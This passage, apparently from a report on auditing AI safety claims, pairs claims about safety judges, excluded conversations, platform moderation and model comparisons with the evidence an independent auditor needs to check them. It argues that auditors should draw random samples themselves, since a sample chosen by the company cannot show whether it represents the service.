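| The judge makes few mistakes | A random sample of test responses to label again |
| The excluded conversations are no riskier than the rest | A sample of those conversations, with privacy protections |
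| The platform misses few violations | A random sample of the content it left up |
| One company's model is safer than another's | Permission to run the same test on both, under the same conditions |

Some arrangements for this exist. MLCommons keeps its full records for authorised auditors and researchers, and one member organisation has reviewed the code behind its attacks. The Digital Services Act gives researchers a route to platforms' data, though Trujillo and colleagues note that it has faced substantial barriers in practice.

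Auditors also need to draw the sample themselves, at random, from the full set of conversations, including those the company excluded. If the company chooses which 1,000 conversations to hand over, an auditor can check whether it labelled them correctly, but not whether they represent the service.
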